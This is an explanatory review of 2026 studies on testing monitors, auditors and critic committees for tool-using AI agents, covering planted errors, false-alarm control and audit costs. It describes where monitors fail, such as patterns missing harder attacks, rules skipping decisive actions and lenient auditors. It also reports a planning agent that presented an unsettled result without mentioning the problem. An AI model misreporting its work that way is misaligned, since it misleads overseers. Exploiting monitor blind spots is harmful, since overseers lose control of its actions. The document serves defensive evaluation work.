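When an agent accepts a planted error, it may have ignored evidence against the error, or it may never have seen any. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, tested how often each happens. They planted false information in what tools returned to customer-service agents in simulated shops and airlines, using four kinds of fault:

- A return flight's date moved to before the outbound flight.
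- The category of a payment method changed.
- One option of an ordered product replaced with another.
- A flight change that the tool reported as successful but never made.

They ran 30 cases of each kind on agents using five models, for a total of 1,191 runs with a fault. An agent got a faulty task only if it had first solved the clean version. In each case, at least one permitted sequence of steps had to show the agent the contradicting evidence before it used the false information. This makes the case fair, but an agent may not take those steps.

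With the wrong dates and payment categories, agents received the evidence of the fault at the same time as the fault itself. They still relied on the false date in all 149 runs that could be assessed, and on the false payment category in 89 of 150. With the flight change, an agent had to look up the reservation again to discover that nothing had changed. The table shows when each agent saw that evidence.

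| Model | Before using the false confirmation | Only afterwards | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 83% | 3% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 8% | 80% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4% | 22% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 0% | 100% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Terra relied on the false confirmation in every run, so a test that reported only this rate would score them the same. But V4-Pro never looked at the reservation and Terra usually looked too late, so neither result shows that the model ignores evidence it already has. Across the five models, agents relied on the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs. Of those 101 runs, they saw the evidence beforehand in 17, saw it afterwards in 27, and never saw it in 57.

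Small details of the test changed these results. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the reservation again, the agent saw the evidence in time in none of the 115 runs, down from 54, and relied on the false confirmation in all 115, up from 76.

The timing of the scoring also matters. By the end, agents had stopped endorsing the false confirmation in 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late. A test that scored only the agent's last position would count these runs as recoveries, even though the agent had already acted on the error. He and colleagues recommend measuring separately whether an agent avoids the error, whether it later changes its mind, and whether it repairs the consequences.

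They also compared automated judges with human reviewers on 120 of the runs. One judge, which had a description of the planted fault, gave a verdict on 20 runs in which the agent had not relied on the fault. In 16 of them, it reported that the agent had. A developer who uses a model to score the test therefore needs to check a sample by hand.

These were single agents using tools, but the same distinction applies to checkers in a pipeline. A reviewer that approves the $65 million needs the accounts if it didn't receive them, and different instructions or a different model if it did. The test log should therefore record what evidence the checker had when it gave its verdict.

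### Whether planted errors resemble real ones

Even a fair test can mislead if it uses the wrong errors. In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) tested a monitor on 1,000 messages written by a language model, half of them attacks. The monitor included four text patterns, which caught 130 of the 180 easy attacks and none of the 320 harder ones. Much of this result follows from the test's design, because an attack's difficulty level largely depended on whether it contained the phrases in those patterns. Many harmless messages also contained the phrases on purpose, which probably raised the false alarm rate above what ordinary traffic would produce.

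Real mistakes can also be much more uniform than planted ones. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations*, Park, Chung and colleagues (2026) had an agent write 100 scripts for simulating how lithium ions move through a liquid. Without help, the agent got 99 wrong, misusing the same option each time. Random changes to correct scripts would be unlikely to reproduce that mistake, so a checker's detection rate on those changes would be weak evidence of its performance on this task.

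A developer can combine the two approaches by running the pipeline many times, noting the mistakes it makes, and planting those mistakes in correct runs. The planted errors are then realistic, and their locations are known. The test still leaves out mistakes that nobody has noticed.

Graders also need a record of each planted error to tell whether a critic found it or complained about something else. In the code-review experiments by McAleese and colleagues, contractors explained each bug they inserted as if they had found it in a review. The researchers also asked whether each critique missed serious problems and whether it contained invented ones, because a single quality score would mix the two.

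### Limiting false alarms over a long run

Many checkers give a score after every step, and each new score is another chance for a false alarm. If a checker had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging a good run at each of ten steps, it would flag about 40% of good runs at least once. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to limit the false-alarm rate over the whole run.

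A verifier whose probabilities are accurate can still raise many false alarms when its scores are used to stop runs. Suppose it gives 99,000 runs a 0.5% chance of success and another 1,000 runs a 50% chance, and both figures are exactly right. The first group contains 495 successes and the second contains 500. A developer who stops every run with a score below 1% would stop 495 of the 995 successful runs, about half.

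*E-valuator* instead compares how common a sequence of scores is among failed and successful runs. After step *t*, it calculates

M = P(scores up to step *t* | the run fails) ÷ P(scores up to step *t* | the run succeeds)

A ratio of 4 means the sequence is four times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. The method estimates this ratio from past runs with known outcomes, using a simple statistical model for each step. It then finds the highest ratio that each successful run in a separate set of past runs reached at any step, and sets the alarm threshold near the top of those values.

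The developer chooses a maximum false alarm rate, α, and an accepted risk, δ, that the threshold will fail to keep to it. The guarantee is that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, no more than a share α of successful runs will ever trigger an alarm. This requires at least log δ ÷ log(1 − α) successful runs for setting the threshold:

| Maximum false alarm rate (α) | Risk of exceeding it (δ) | Successful runs needed |
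|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 22 |
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |

With fewer runs, the method never raises an alarm. If half the tasks in a 50-task pilot went to estimating the ratio and 80% of the rest succeeded, only 20 successful runs would remain, which is too few even for the top row.

The guarantee also assumes that future runs come from the same distribution as the past ones. A new model, a different kind of task or an attacker who adapts to the checker could break that assumption. Even when the guarantee holds, the checker may not catch anything, since a checker whose scores carry no information can meet the limit by raising no alarms. When failures are rare, most of the alarms it does raise may still be false.

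Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six sets of mathematics and general questions, and it stayed within the chosen false-alarm limit on all of them. On HotPotQA with a limit of 40%, using the verifier's raw scores flagged 84% of failed runs but also 60% of successful ones. *E-valuator* flagged 78% of failed runs and 31% of successful ones. That is a clear improvement, but few pipelines could tolerate false alarms on 31% of successful runs. The verifiers' scores only weakly separated failed runs from successful ones, with AUROCs of about 0.6 to 0.7, and changing the threshold cannot correct that.

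Stopping runs early when they seemed likely to fail produced modest savings. On one set of mathematics problems, the method used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have done almost as well. In the best reported case, the method kept up to 90% of the accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

### Auditing everything or only what a rule selects

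A checker that reads every action can cost more than a developer is willing to pay. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (Zhang, Yang and Xu, 2026) used inexpensive rules to choose which actions a model should audit. A rule might select any action that deletes data, or one that sends data out after the agent has read something sensitive. The auditing model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, also rewrote the rules and its own instructions over five rounds, using examples of missed harm and false alarms.

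The final test replayed 149 recorded runs of office tasks, 81 of them harmful.

| Method | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Original rules and instructions | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Tuned rules and instructions | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned version missed seven more harmful runs than the full audit and used 69% fewer tokens. Which is better depends on how common harm is. If 10 of every 1,000 runs were harmful, the full audit would catch about one more of them and use 33 million more tokens. That could still be worthwhile if the harmful action would destroy a customer's data.

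The lower false alarm rate is much less certain, because it is based on a difference of eight versus four safe runs. On another set of 33 safe runs, the tuned version had a false alarm rate of 24.2%, compared with 12.1% for the original rules and instructions.

The original version did badly even though it sent most actions to the auditor. Skipped actions probably don't fully explain its poor results, so the rewritten instructions may have mattered as much as the rules. The tuned version missed ten harmful runs that only the full audit caught. In five of them, the rules didn't send the decisive action to the auditor, and in the other five, the auditor was too lenient.

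Zhang and colleagues counted it as a detection when the company providing the audit model refused a request because of its content. Such refusals, which did not reflect the auditor's judgement, accounted for 14 of the 59 harmful runs that the tuned version flagged. Without refusals, the detection rate would be at least 55.6%, compared with at least 64.2% for the full audit. A planted factual error would not normally trigger a refusal, and it might not trigger a rule either, because a message giving sales of $65 million looks like routine work.

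### What each layer of a monitor adds

The Sentinel monitor that Gosmar and Dahl tested combines three layers: the text patterns, a check for suspicious sequences of messages, and a language model. It raises an alert if any layer does. The table shows what the layers flagged, separately and together, among 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages.

| Layers | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
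| Text patterns | 130 | 50 |
| Sequence check | 28 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 419 | 57 |
| All three, with Gemma | 419 | 84 |
| Qwen3 8B | 217 | 11 |
| All three, with Qwen | 276 | 58 |

Adding the other layers to Gemma produced 27 more false alarms and no new detections. With Qwen, they produced 59 more detections and 47 more false alarms. A developer therefore has to test a new layer together with the existing ones.

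Qwen's low detection rate came largely from its threshold. Gosmar and Dahl chose a lower threshold using half of the messages, then tested it on the other half. There, Qwen's detection rate rose from 39.7% to 68.9% and its false alarm rate rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. This was a much better trade-off between detections and false alarms than adding the other layers, and it required no new component.

The text patterns could still save some model calls. Gosmar and Dahl let the two most precise patterns raise an alert on their own and sent everything else to the model. With Gemma, this gave the same totals as the model alone and avoided 89 of 1,000 calls. On the laptop used for the test, each call took about 9.5 seconds, while the patterns took well under a millisecond.

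The main test provides little evidence about the sequence check because almost every conversation had only one message. In a separate test with longer conversations, the check caught 40 of 50 attacks but also flagged 25 of 50 harmless conversations. Those 25 were all the harmless conversations in which somebody had a legitimate reason to repeat a question.

### A critic committee for atomistic simulations

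Park and colleagues built Paimon, a system that simulates materials at the level of atoms. One agent plans the work and assigns each part to an agent that specialises in a particular program. A critic committee reviews each specialist's work before the specialist submits a simulation or finishes its part.

The committee consists of two GPT-5 critics that judge the work independently. Each votes with one of four labels, and fixed rules turn the votes into "pass", "revise" or "fail". A "revise" verdict comes with feedback, and the committee is limited to two turns. If the work fails, the system normally clears the agent's memory and tries once more. After that, the planning agent receives a summary of the last objections, so a dispute can't continue indefinitely.

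The researchers tested the committee on mistakes that the agents made themselves. On a heat-conduction task, adding the committee raised the share of correct scripts from 72% to 95%. The usual mistake was a missing option, which a critic could find by comparing the script with the program's manual. On a harder task, depositing copper on a surface, the share rose from 19% to 34%. Each figure measures the final results for 100 scripts, so it includes any harm from mistaken objections. But the critics ran on a stronger model than the agent that wrote the scripts, so some of the gain may come from that model rather than from the second review.

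A complete simulation took about 12 hours on a graphics processor, too long to repeat hundreds of times. Park and colleagues therefore gave the system precomputed results each time it passed a checkpoint, which let them test 300 runs of each version. They were most concerned about "silent" errors, where a simulation finishes normally but gives a plausible wrong answer. Among runs that reached the last stage, the share that gave a wrong answer within a factor of two of the right one fell from 17.8% to 7.5% when they added the committee.

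They also ran the whole process 30 times with real simulations and the committee. Four runs still ended in a silent error, which is consistent with a true rate from about 5% to 30%. In one of them, the planning agent reported a result that had not settled to a stable value and did not mention the problem. The committee reviews the parts of the work separately, so a test of its verdicts alone could miss a mistake introduced in the final report.
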